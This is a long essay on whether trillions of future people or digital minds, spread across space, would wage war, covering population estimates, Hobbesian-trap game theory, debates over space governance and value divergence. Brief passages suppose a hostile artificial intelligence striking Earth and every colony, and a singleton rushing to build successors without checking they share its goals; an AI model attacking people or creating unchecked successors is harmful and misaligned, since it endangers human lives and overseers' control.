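# War and Peace Among Very Large Future Populations

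## The populations in question and what a large-scale conflict would be

A little over eight billion people are alive today, and all but a few in orbit live on Earth. Philosophers, economists and astronomers who write about the long-term future have asked what would follow if humanity's descendants numbered in the trillions or far more, including whether they would live in peace. They might fight wars that destroy more than all earlier wars combined, or they might avoid war but still use much of what they own to guard it from one another. Either outcome would matter more at that scale because most of the people who ever live would belong to these populations.

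Writers on the subject picture two kinds of population. In one, most of the population consists of digital minds living close together. A digital mind runs on computer hardware, whether engineers have copied it from a human brain or built it as software, and its operators can copy, pause and edit it. Such a population can grow as fast as someone can supply machines and power, and thousands of rivals may run in the same building. In the other, descendants of today's humans, biological or digital, settle other planets, then other stars and perhaps other galaxies. *Space colonization*, a wiki entry on the online discussion site EA Forum, reserves "interstellar colonization" for settlements beyond the solar system. If feasible, these would raise the upper limit on the number of future people by many orders of magnitude.

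The two pictures can overlap, and the largest population estimates assume both, but each picture poses different problems for peace. Neighbours on shared hardware could attack each other within a fraction of a second, but they could also watch each other closely. Neighbours in different star systems could not attack as quickly or watch each other as closely.

### How large the populations could be

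In *Futures with Digital Minds*, which bears on the first picture, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy and 7 professional forecasters. Their definition of a digital mind was narrower than the one above. A computer system counted only if it was capable of subjective experience and its capacity to be benefited or harmed was at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 40% chance that one exists by 2040 and a 65% chance that one exists by 2100.

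Caviola and Saad then told participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created no later than 2040, and asked how long digital minds would take to match the combined "welfare capacity" of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Answers varied widely, and the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years even without the people who answered "never". Some participants defended the fast answer by estimating the hardware required. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, a trillion minds need 10^27, and that much effective computing power might already exist when the first digital mind appears. Others expected shortages of energy or capital, legal bans, or little demand for machines that feel anything.

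Caviola and Saad recruited largely through research groups and networks that already take digital minds seriously, and they warn that the sample probably leans towards people who think such minds are likely or important. Welfare capacity also doesn't measure the number of minds, since a few minds with enormous capacity could equal a trillion humans. The number of independent parties matters more for a question about war, and the survey provides only indirect evidence about it. Participants expected companies to lead production in the first decade, mostly in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, so a trillion minds could start out under very few owners.

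The far larger figures in this literature are estimates of what physics would permit, not forecasts. The best known comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain needs at most about 10^17. Together, these figures imply that the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated human minds at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10^38 lives. For readers who doubt that software can have a mind, Bostrom added a biological estimate of 10^10 people around an average star, or 10^23 in all.

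In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković reached a higher number by starting from energy. He took the starlight of the same supercluster, at least 10^12 times the Sun's output, and asked how many bits of information a civilisation could process with it. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for processing each bit, which falls with temperature, and he assumed computers as cold as the background radiation of space, 2.73 kelvin. That gives 5 × 10^70 bits per century, multiplied by the fraction *q* of the energy that goes into useful computing. If *q* is one tenth and one human being is equated with 10^23 bits, each century of delay loses about 5 × 10^46 human lifetimes. Ćirković's later reply to a critic, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, repeats 10^46 as a more likely figure than Bostrom's 10^38.

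Most of the gap of eight orders of magnitude probably comes from the last step of the division rather than from a disagreement about physics. Ćirković took 10^23 bits from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who calculated it in 1979 from the heat a human body gives off, about 200 watts, during a moment of awareness lasting about a second. A lifetime contains about two billion seconds. If a whole life therefore takes about 2 × 10^32 bits, Ćirković's total drops to between 10^37 and 10^38, close to Bostrom's.

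Bostrom and Ćirković also rely on assumptions that no calculation can check. Ćirković supposes that humanity is the first technological civilisation in the supercluster, that its descendants can settle all of it, and that they want as much conscious experience as possible. He calls his estimate of the loss conservative, even a lower limit, partly because it leaves out the risk that a civilisation which delays settling space dies out first. He also sets aside the social factors that would decide how many minds exist. The exact exponent matters little for the question of war. Even a trillionth of Bostrom's biological figure is 100 billion people, about a dozen times today's population.

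### Conflict and waste

A large-scale conflict is organised violence, or the carrying out of threats, between groups that each control a large share of a population or its resources. Among digital minds, one group might attack another without anything that looks like a weapon, by deleting its members, seizing the machines they run on or cutting their power. The definition includes carrying out threats because a group that carries out a threat to wreck a rival's data centres destroys as much as an invader would.

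Defining large-scale conflict by the share of people affected has the uncomfortable consequence that a war killing a billion people would not count in a population of 10^23. Such a war would be more than ten times as deadly as the Second World War, but it would kill only one person in a hundred trillion. The definition picks out conflicts that could decide how the whole population lives, rather than ranking conflicts by the suffering they cause.

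Wasteful competition is nonviolent rivalry that uses up resources all sides would rather have kept. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) gives two examples: arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and a race to colonise space in which the racers use up the resources they are racing for. The second example comes from the economist Robin Hanson.

Such waste could matter as much as war because it need never stop. Suppose a population faces a one-in-ten chance of a war that would permanently destroy half of what it has. The expected loss is 5%. If mutual suspicion instead permanently takes a tenth of everyone's output, the loss is a certain 10%. Ćirković scores a civilisation by its total experience over its entire history, calculated as the integral over time of *N*(*t*), the number of minds alive, multiplied by *σ*(*t*), the average amount of experience each of them has. On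 this measure too, a war from which people recover reduces experience only for a time, while permanent rivalry reduces it for as long as the civilisation lasts. War could still matter more, because some wars leave no survivors or leave a tyrant in charge for good, and violence causes suffering that an idle warship does not. The comparison depends on how completely people would recover from a war, which nobody knows.

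### Three terms

Bostrom coined the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The state plays a similar role when two neighbours quarrel over a fence. They go to court because neither could win a fight against the police. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code whose followers enforce it by favouring one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton while independent colonies remained within reach.

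A large-scale conflict could hardly begin under a working singleton. But nothing outside the singleton could correct its mistakes, so if it turned bad, the whole civilisation would too. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. If he is right, the danger of war lies mainly in the period before one forms, including any attempt to create one by force.

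Where no such authority exists, fear can be enough to start a war. In a Hobbesian trap, named after the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, two sides that both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will attack first. For example, a homeowner with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each knows that the other may shoot out of fear, which gives them both a reason to shoot. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two fully rational players, with a small initial chance of attack growing as each side takes the other's fear into account.

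*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) models the decision to go to war as a game between two leaders, who choose at the same moment whether to attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of zero. Attacking lowers a leader's payoff by an amount *c*, which only that leader knows. If one attacks while the other holds back, the attacker also gains *μ* and the other loses *d*, which is larger than *μ*. A leader whose *c* is below *μ* attacks whatever the other does. A leader whose *c* lies between *μ* and *d* prefers to hold back if the other holds back, but to attack if the other attacks.

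Let *μ* be 1 and *d* be 12, and let *c* fall anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal likelihood. Only one leader in ten is then an aggressor by nature. But because any leader might face one of these aggressors, everyone with *c* below 2.1 does better to attack. Now 21% of leaders attack, which makes attacking the better choice for everyone with *c* below about 3.3, and after a few more steps of the same reasoning no peaceful leader is left. Baliga and Sjöström show that universal attack is the only equilibrium whenever *d* exceeds the highest possible *c*. If *d* falls to 5, some leaders would rather suffer an attack than join a war, and the share of attackers stops rising at about 17%. The share of natural aggressors is still one in ten, so the difference is due to the smaller harm from being caught off guard.

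That penalty depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Defence has the advantage if a thief needs $500 worth of tools to open a $50 lock, and offence has it if a $5 screwdriver is enough. When offence has the advantage, a side gains more by striking first and loses more by waiting, so *μ* and *d* both rise and the sides fall into the trap more easily.

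### Distance and delay

Communication is one way out of the trap. Baliga and Sjöström find that if natural aggressors are rare enough, exchanging messages that have no direct effect on either side's payoffs can bring the chance of an attack close to zero. But a message takes at least the light delay, which is the time light needs to cross the distance between two populations, and a question and its answer take at least twice that. No technology consistent with known physics can shorten this delay.

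| Distance | One-way light delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within the solar system | Minutes to hours | Earth to Mars, 3 to 22 minutes; Earth to Neptune, about 4 hours |
| Between nearby stars | Years to decades | Sun to Proxima Centauri, 4.2 years |
| Across the galaxy | Up to about 100,000 years | Sun to the centre of the Milky Way, about 26,000 years |
| Between galaxies | Millions of years | Milky Way to Andromeda, about 2.5 million years |

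In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković separates these scales in reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, who expects settlers in space to live in constant fear of war. He considers delays within the solar system trivial and compares those between nearby stars with the delays of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. He argues that delay could have some of the effects Torres fears only at the two largest scales. The comparison with empires understates the delay between stars, since a Roman order reached the frontier in weeks or months, while a signal between nearby stars takes years. It also assumes minds that think at human speed. For a digital mind running a thousand times faster, a signal to the far side of the Earth would seem to take about a minute, and one to Mars between two days and two weeks. Populations of such minds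 could be strangers to each other even at distances that people today consider short.

War is impossible between populations that are far enough apart. Ćirković explains that because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, every region of space has a horizon beyond which communication is never possible. Weapons could not cross that horizon either. Bostrom points out that several singletons could exist in regions separated in this way without ever disturbing one another.

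Nobody has observed a population of either kind, so all the evidence on whether it would fight is indirect. Political theorists and philosophers argue about what people do without a common government, and whether descendants of the same ancestors would go on wanting the same things. Economists and game theorists build formal models of bargaining, first strikes between strangers, minds that others can copy and inspect, and growth that runs into scarcity, and some researchers run such models as simulations. Physicists can calculate what it would take to attack or defend a distant star. Historians and political scientists study the record of past wars, and experimenters have watched people, and lately AI agents, play games of conflict for small stakes. Physical limits, such as a limit on the speed of a missile, would apply to any future population. The record of wars between states is a less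 certain guide, because it describes people who lived on one planet and could not copy themselves.

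## Political arguments about settlers without a common government

Thomas Hobbes held that people fight for gain, for safety and for a reputation that deters others. Each act of violence gives other people more reason to commit the next, and he thought the cycle stops only when everyone submits to a Leviathan, a single power strong enough to punish any of them. In 2018 Torres applied the same reasoning to settlers in space, in a paper for the journal *Futures* and a shorter essay for *Nautilus*, and concluded that humanity should put off leaving Earth for as long as it can.

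### Torres's argument

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Settlers in space can avoid a catastrophic war only under some institution that plays the Leviathan's part.
2. Nobody can build such an institution across space.
3. So if humanity settles space, it cannot rule out a catastrophic war.

Torres supports the first premise with the security dilemma, a concept from international relations in which the fear behind a Hobbesian trap sets off an arms race. If one person carries a knife for protection, a neighbour sees a threat and buys a gun. A state ends the arms race by removing both neighbours' need for weapons.

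The second premise rests mainly on distance. Police who arrive three weeks after a robbery are of little use, and between stars the delay would be far longer. News of an uprising at Gliese 581, about 20 light years away, would take about 20 years to reach Earth. If Earth then sent a ship at a quarter of the speed of light, it would arrive about a century after the uprising began. Torres also expects settlers' descendants to become so different in body and belief that they could barely understand one another, let alone agree on a government.

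Even so, the first premise needs more support than the security dilemma gives it. The United States and the Soviet Union had no ruler above them, and the threat of retaliation helped keep them from attacking each other. Torres therefore argues separately that deterrence would fail in space. With perhaps billions of species, a victim might not know whom to retaliate against, and new weapons might outpace any defence. A settlement could then have reason to strike first, without malice, because it feared what a neighbour might do later.

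The conclusion in Danaher's version is weak, since a war that nobody can rule out may still be very unlikely. Torres often claims more. In the Nautilus essay, Torres says at one point that settling space could raise the risk of annihilation, but later that conflict would be "extremely difficult to avoid". The *Futures* paper counts a permanent state of fear and war among the most probable results. Danaher thinks the weak reading is the better one, and the premises support nothing stronger. Robbery can't be ruled out in a town without police, but the number of robberies depends on what people own, how well they lock it up and how badly others want it.

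The weak conclusion is still enough to support Torres's advice to delay, because Torres judges options by "maximin", a rule that favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. But the worst outcomes of staying on Earth are terrible too. Torres assumes that no other technological species could settle the universe. Ćirković points out that if one exists and Torres is right about future weapons, a humanity that never left Earth would be at its mercy. Torres could answer that a war among trillions would be worse than the loss of one planet. Danaher objects to this style of reasoning because almost any activity could lead to some far-fetched catastrophe. He adds that people who reason this way are the most likely to strike first at a speculative threat.

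The strong conclusion is needed to show that huge future populations would fight, not just that they could. Most replies to Torres count more against this conclusion than against the weaker one.

### What distant settlers would fight over

Danaher suspects that isolation would make war less likely. He says a Hobbesian trap arises when people compete for scarce resources and see a rival as a threat. Settlers who live off their own star and seldom hear from anyone else do neither, and he asks why they should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. Ćirković likewise sees little reason for plunder. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy's stars, a billion or more would remain for anyone to take without a fight. Defenders facing defeat could also destroy whatever the raiders had come for.

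I find this convincing about gain, but it leaves fear mostly untouched.

A settlement that wants nothing from its neighbour may still fear what the neighbour's descendants will be able to do in a thousand years, and Torres's first striker acts on that fear. So Danaher's reply succeeds if distant neighbours can't seriously harm each other, but is much weaker if they can. The point about plunder also depends on a supply of unclaimed stars, which would eventually run out if populations kept growing.

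### How far a government can reach

Ćirković objects to the second premise, complaining that Torres treats settling the solar system, nearby stars and other galaxies as one case. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, gives rough numbers for the difference, using an estimate from Kevin Kohler, who looked at the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Kohler concluded that a government can hold together if a one-way message takes no more than about three months and an army can arrive within about six months. Neptune is well within the limit for messages, but even the nearest star is far outside both limits.

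*Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022) draws the same lesson from American history. A message from Earth takes about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, when delegates from the American states drafted a federal constitution. But a government must also be able to send forces. With present rockets, a force could reach Mars within six months but would take years to reach Neptune.

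Kohler's limits are also based on empires whose subjects thought at human speed. Digital minds running a thousand times faster would experience three months in about two hours, so Neptune, which is about four light-hours away, would be outside those limits.

For settlers who think at human speed, the second premise looks false for Mars and plausible for the stars. This is a problem for Torres's Nautilus essay, which addresses its warning to organisations that hope to settle Mars. Distance hampers armies as well as police, so the argument needs a range of distances at which settlers can attack each other but no government can control them. Such a range may well exist, because a weapon has to arrive only once, while a government has to keep receiving reports and sending orders.

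### Peace without a ruler

States on Earth have no common government either, yet most are at peace with most others most of the time. Some political scientists credit democracy, because democracies seldom fight each other, and others credit trade, because war would cost both partners too much. According to Danaher, Torres replies that nothing guarantees that settlements will be democracies or trade with one another.

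That is true, but the lack of a guarantee supports only the weak conclusion. For the strong one, Torres would need reasons to expect democracy and trade to be rare, and there are some. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* argues that settlers will find it hard to leave and will need rigid organisation to stay alive, so Western-style democracy may be unusual among them. This is more persuasive for a sealed habitat of a few thousand people than for a planet of a billion. Carrying goods between stars would probably cost more than making them on arrival. Settlers could still trade designs and discoveries by radio, but losing those would hurt less than losing food or fuel.

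### Deudney's case about the solar system

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres's paper, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) against what he calls "habitat expansion", which includes colonies, asteroid mining and large structures in space. His argument doesn't depend on interstellar distances. According to a review in The Space Review, he derives twelve propositions from geopolitical theory and concludes that people should not settle space at all, or at least not for several centuries. He does support some activity in space. Crawford writes that he wants more space science, more satellites to monitor arms-control agreements and protection against asteroids.

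Gottlieb lists six dangers that Deudney sees in space settlement. Two are war and totalitarian rule. Deudney also expects settlers to loosen restraints on dangerous technology, turn methods for deflecting asteroids into weapons, evolve into beings alien to us and create hazards that nobody has yet imagined. His argument about war describes a solar system with no authority above the settlements. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* reports that he expects this system to be "extremely offense dominant", the condition in which even peaceful leaders fall most easily into a Hobbesian trap.

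This provides a mechanism for the strong conclusion, and Danaher's point about neighbours 200 light years away doesn't count against it. But Deudney's argument also depends on offence having such an advantage, which is a question for physics and engineering, and on settlers failing to form a common government even where messages take only minutes or hours.

Deudney supports his second claim by arguing that people have not overcome anarchy between states on Earth, where conditions are favourable, so they are even less likely to do so across several planets. Crawford replies that humanity must solve this problem on Earth anyway to survive, and that if it does, it could also solve it in space. These positions are compatible, but Deudney and Crawford disagree about how likely a common government is. Both argue by analogy, Deudney from failed attempts to federate the British Empire and Crawford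 from the United States.

Gottlieb takes the danger of war seriously but asks how much greater it would be with space colonies than without them. He argues that people will alter their bodies and build dangerous machines whether or not anyone leaves Earth. He leans tentatively towards settling space.

Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, shares Deudney's worry about conflict but considers settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival, so he wants governments to agree on rules for it first. They have made almost no progress on this in recent decades, so he doubts they will finish in time. He also warns of "aberrations", in which settlement goes badly without any war. In the example Gottlieb takes from him, two billion people on Venus have chronic breathing problems because an attempt to make the planet habitable has failed.

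### The argument from numbers

In 2025 Jordan Stone, then a doctoral student, offered an argument that needs no theory of why settlers would fight. Some disasters might spread through an entire galaxy once started, such as self-replicating machines designed to kill. Suppose that each of *N* independent settlements has a probability *p* of starting one, whether through malice, by accident or from a wish to end suffering. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, the results are:

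| Number of settlements | Chance that at least one starts a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

More time raises the risk just as more settlements do, because every settlement could start a disaster in each new century. Stone considers a disaster practically certain across hundreds of millions of star systems and billions of years. To keep the total risk below 1% with 100 million settlements, *p* would have to be below about one in ten billion.

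The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the settlements' risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that physics allows a galaxy-destroying weapon and a 90% chance that it doesn't. Let *p* be one in 100,000 if the weapon is possible and zero if it isn't, so the average is still one in a million. With ten million settlements, the total risk is then 10% rather than 99.995%, and adding more settlements can't raise it. Safeguards that every settlement inherits from Earth could also correlate the risks.

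Gottlieb notes that a hostile artificial intelligence able to strike Earth would probably strike every colony too, in which case spreading out would offer no protection.

Risks may also fall over time. If a civilisation faces a 1% risk of destruction every century, the chance that it is destroyed within 1,000 centuries is 99.996%. If the risk starts at 1% but halves every century, the total risk never exceeds about 2%, however many centuries pass. A slower decline might not be enough. If the risk is 1% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the total is only about 7% after 1,000 centuries but approaches 100% over unlimited time. These are risks for the whole civilisation, so while the number of settlements is growing, the risk from each one has to fall even faster.

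For war, the most important assumption is that the disaster spreads. If each disaster destroyed only the star system where it began, and *p* were one in a million, about ten out of ten million settlements would be lost. The formula would still give 99.995%, but that would be the chance of losing at least one system. A war between two such systems would not be a large-scale conflict as defined earlier, because neither side would control a large share of the population.

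Stone accepts this and relies only on threats that could cross a galaxy. Stone isn't certain that any particular threat is both possible and able to destroy a galactic civilisation, but thinks it extremely likely that at least one on the list is. Without such a threat, large numbers make a war somewhere almost inevitable but give little reason to expect a war everywhere. A local war would need some other way to spread, such as alliances or fear that drew in one neighbour after another.

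### A singleton formed before anyone leaves

If people cannot form a common government once they have dispersed, an obvious remedy is to form one beforehand and send it with them. To guard against the disasters Stone has in mind, such a singleton would have to stop every settlement from building a galaxy-destroying weapon, breaking away or creating a rival power. Stone thinks it would need to know almost everything that happens, be able to intervene anywhere and adapt to dangers nobody has foreseen. It would probably have to be a superintelligent machine, and Stone compares the requirements to a description of God.

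The economist Robin Hanson claims that central control ends once settlers leave. Kohler's limits support him if control means sending orders from a capital, because the capital would hear about a rebellion years after it began. But a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, could instead place an enforcer in every settlement, each with the same rules and the authority to act alone. This would fail if the enforcers came to want different things, or if settlers overpowered one and armed themselves for years before anyone elsewhere knew.

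Crawford proposes a less drastic arrangement, a federation that every colony would belong to from its founding and that would deal only with matters no colony can handle alone. His model is the United States, which added 37 states to the original thirteen and fought only one war among its members, the Civil War. He argues that there would have been many more wars without the federation, which is plausible but can't be tested.

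Crawford also acknowledges an objection from the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who pointed out that Americans thought of themselves as one people before they had a common state. He hopes that seeing Earth from space will help create a similar feeling among humans generally. Even if it does, a federation run by messages and elections could cover the solar system but probably not the stars.

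Any authority strong enough to prevent war might also become a tyranny. Ćirković argues that if diversity led to war, as Torres believes, rulers would have to suppress it on Earth as well as in space. He finds this repugnant, and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity rather than on diversity. He admits in a footnote that much of this objection also applies to Bostrom's singleton.

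Deudney fears that colonies would push a world government towards tyranny. A government of the whole Earth would have no outside enemy to arm against, but independent colonies would be potential enemies, and free governments tend to give up their freedoms when they feel threatened. Crawford answers that colonies inside a federation would pose no such threat, and that dividing power between levels of government would make it hard for any one level to seize control. He concedes that American institutions have recently come under strain.

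How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting to prevent a war depends on how bad each would be. Suppose a war would destroy half of everything people value and a permanent tyranny would destroy all of it. A singleton certain to prevent the war would then be worth forming only if its chance of becoming a tyranny were less than half the chance of war without it.

The powers a common government needs depend on how much the worst weapons can destroy. If one laboratory could destroy a galaxy, someone would have to inspect every laboratory in every settlement for as long as the civilisation lasted. A federation that left local matters to its members could hardly do that. If the worst weapon could destroy only one star system, Crawford's looser arrangement might be enough, and settlers beyond its reach might do fairly well with no common government.

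## Philosophical arguments about diverging values

Torres expects war in space partly because of value divergence, in which populations that share an ancestor develop increasingly different aims. The forecast assumes both that settlers' descendants would diverge in this way and that divergence would make war more likely. The second assumption could be false even if the first is true, since populations that want different things may have nothing to fight over, and wanting the same star may lead them to war.

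### Why aims would drift apart

*War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg 2013) gives a simple model of how populations inherit preferences. Every population has one of two sets of preferences, and each new population keeps its parent's set with probability *μ*. Two offshoots of the same parent match if both kept its preferences or both changed them, so the chance of a match is *μ*² + (1 − *μ*)². If *μ* is 0.9, they match 82% of the time. Populations that share only a grandparent match 70% of the time. If their last common ancestor is ten generations back, the chance is 51%, about the same as for two unrelated populations. With thousands of possible sets instead of two, unrelated populations would hardly ever match.

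Isolation could lower *μ* because settlers decades from their nearest neighbour would feel little pressure to conform. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that much of today's moral agreement comes from such pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries abolished the slave trade because Britain pushed them to.

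People also agree today because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to weaken once everyone has plenty of both and can pursue their final aims precisely. For example, a population devoted to pleasure might end up in uniform bliss with hardly any desires left, and a population devoted to satisfying desires would see little value in that.

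Cultures can drift apart without any pressure to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. If each wanders at random, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so doubling the distance takes four times as long. Deliberate self-modification would speed up the divergence. Some people might stay human while others copied themselves into computers and edited the copies.

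There is a little evidence that contact between countries doesn't prevent their values from diverging. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared countries' answers to 40 questions from the World Values Survey and found that differences had grown on 27 of them, during decades when trade and communication were expanding. The gap is widest between Western countries and the rest, on matters such as divorce and homosexuality. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the result but warn that they haven't vetted it and that such findings depend on which values researchers include.

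Selection, by contrast, can make populations more alike. If patient people save more than impatient ones, they may eventually own nearly everything. But they could be saving for very different things, such as their own pleasure or a misguided ideology.

### What could hold aims in place

Digital minds can keep *μ* close to 1 in a way that humans can't. Suppose a settlement keeps three copies of its founding values and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place between checks, the chance that two copies have errors there is about three in a trillion. Even if *μ* were only 0.999999, two populations that split 10,000 generations ago would match 98% of the time in Spolaore and Wacziarg's model.

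This protects the record, but a mind that learns will keep changing how it reads the record. Two settlements could both preserve the instruction "protect every person" exactly and still disagree about whether a digital mind is a person. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks it would be very hard to preserve goals in complex systems that keep learning for billions of years. He expects goals to diverge between galaxies that are out of contact with each other, perhaps far enough to lead to fighting.

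A population could refuse to learn or upgrade, but it might then fall behind neighbours that did not refuse. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011) reports a suggestion from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld that even a singleton might face this problem. If it feared aliens, it might hurry to build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals.

Some writers nonetheless think advanced AI could produce societies that remain stable for billions of years, a possibility known as lock-in. In the Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"*, one proponent ranks lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's argument and admits that the main discussion of it is "pretty hand-wavy". Error correction makes lock-in possible in principle, but nobody has shown that a mind can keep the same aims for that long while learning and competing with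 others.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's aims would converge even if everyone thought about them for a long time, with help from machines wiser than any philosopher. They argue that if there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the truth might strike most people as alien. People could learn it without acting on it, as many do who believe they should give more to charity, or they could avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, nothing would make people who start with different values converge. Even two people who both came to want as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind produce them with the fewest resources.

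It also matters which values people converge on. If everyone came to want the same state of the universe, it would matter much less who controlled which star, but if they all wanted as many stars as possible for themselves, they would still be rivals.

### Ćirković's argument about motives

Ćirković thinks the drives behind war may disappear whatever happens to aims in general. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and he is "reasonably certain" that minds will leave them behind once they no longer reproduce through a genetic lottery. He gives the example of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which minds living in virtual cities copy themselves easily, send some copies to other galaxies and merge again with those that are willing. These minds have no genes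 to pass on and face no threats from their surroundings, so he expects societies like theirs to be much more peaceful than ours.

A mind copied from a human brain would start out with that human's temper. Unless someone edited the temper out, exact copying would preserve it just as it would preserve a peaceful aim.

Selection doesn't need genes either. It operates wherever things copy themselves, the copies differ, and the differences affect how many further copies there are. Later in the same paper, Ćirković relies on selection to answer the worry that future minds might have any goal whatever. He says that a machine whose goal is to make spaceships would easily defeat one whose goal is to make paperclips, and so would fill the universe with its own values. In his example, selection favours minds that win conflicts, but it needn't always do so. If attackers usually lost more than they gained,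 selection would favour minds that left their neighbours alone, though it might still favour fast growth.

War also does not require aggressive drives. Most leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model would rather hold back, but they attack because of what the other side might do. Scarcity can also lead to attacks. A machine built only to calculate digits of pi needs energy, and it would have a reason to seize a neighbour's supply if it could not get energy more easily elsewhere.

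Ćirković grants that conflicting goals and ideologies can cause conflict without any inherited aggression. But he asks whether they are the real reasons for wars or only the justifications, and he places the burden of proof on anyone who, like Torres, thinks such causes dominate. It is fair to ask Torres for evidence, but a forecast of peace needs evidence too. Ćirković's argument does support a weaker claim. Pride, hatred and revenge have all played a part in human wars, so a population without them would probably fight less often.

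### Whether different populations fight more

Spolaore and Wacziarg use an example to explain why similar people might fight more. Two people are in a room with one chicken sandwich and one ham sandwich. If both prefer chicken, they may fight over it, but if their tastes differ, each can take the one they prefer. The reverse is true if the room has a television. Both people must watch the same programme, so they are more likely to fight over the remote control if their tastes differ.

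Wars between states have mostly been about territory and resources, which one state can usually gain only at another's expense. Spolaore and Wacziarg predicted that closely related populations would fight each other more, because they tend to want the same things, and tested this on conflicts from 1816 to 2001. They measured relatedness by differences in genes that mutate at a steady rate and don't affect survival, which show roughly how long ago two populations separated. An increase of one standard deviation in this genetic distance was associated with a reduction of about 24% in a pair's chance of ever having been in conflict, after controlling for geographical distance, trade, democracy, language and religion.

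The finding counts against the idea that differences between peoples cause war by themselves. But neighbouring peoples with a common past may also have claims to the same land, and statistical controls can't entirely remove the effect of those claims. All human populations are also very similar compared with how different future populations could be, because they all need farmland and water. The 2016 version of the paper, by Spolaore and Wacziarg, adds that rulers have more to gain from conquering people like their own, because those people will want similar policies. This might not apply to the conquest of digital minds, because the conqueror could edit or delete them.

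Diverging values could make separate settlements safer neighbours, since populations that divide the stars among themselves may benefit from having different tastes. But divergence could also make a struggle to found a singleton, a single authority over all of them, more dangerous. They would all have to live under the same rules, so the more their values had diverged, the more each would have to fear from another's victory.

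### Two powers and one galaxy

Even powers that want the same stars may have little reason to fight over them, depending on how much each gains from an additional star. Suppose two equally strong powers can either split a galaxy or fight for all of it, each with an even chance of winning. The loser gets nothing, and each power scores outcomes from 0 to 100.

A power may get diminishing returns from more territory. For example, each additional tenth of the galaxy might give it half of what it still wants. On a scale where 100 is everything it could want, the first tenth would bring it to 50, the second to 75 and the fifth to about 97. Half the galaxy would then be nearly as good as all of it, and almost twice as good as an even chance of getting all or nothing.

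Alternatively, value may rise in proportion to the number of stars held, so each star adds the same value however many a power already has. With 100 stars at stake, a guaranteed half is worth 50, and so is a war that gives an even chance of winning them all. But if the war would destroy a tenth of the stars, fighting is worth only 45, and splitting them is again better.

Tomasik describes a third kind of power, which values resources by the square of the amount it holds. It might believe, for example, that a brain twice as large is four times as valuable. To such a power, half the galaxy is worth only a quarter as much as the whole.

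| How value rises | Certain half | Even gamble on the whole | Same gamble if war destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 97 | 50 | 50 |
| In proportion to stars | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| With the square of stars | 25 | 50 | 40.5 |

Two powers of this last kind would prefer splitting the stars to fighting only if war would destroy more than about 29% of them. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. A coin toss for the galaxy would give them the same odds as a war without the damage, but the loser would have to hand over everything without a fight.

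### Trade between value systems

The best opportunities for peace arise when the two powers value resources differently. Suppose the one with diminishing returns takes 30% of the galaxy and the one with proportional values takes 70%. The first scores 87.5 and the second 70, while each would have expected about 50 from fighting. In a larger example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two groups would each get nearly everything they wanted. People with ordinary ideas of a good life could take the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, took every other galaxy within reach.

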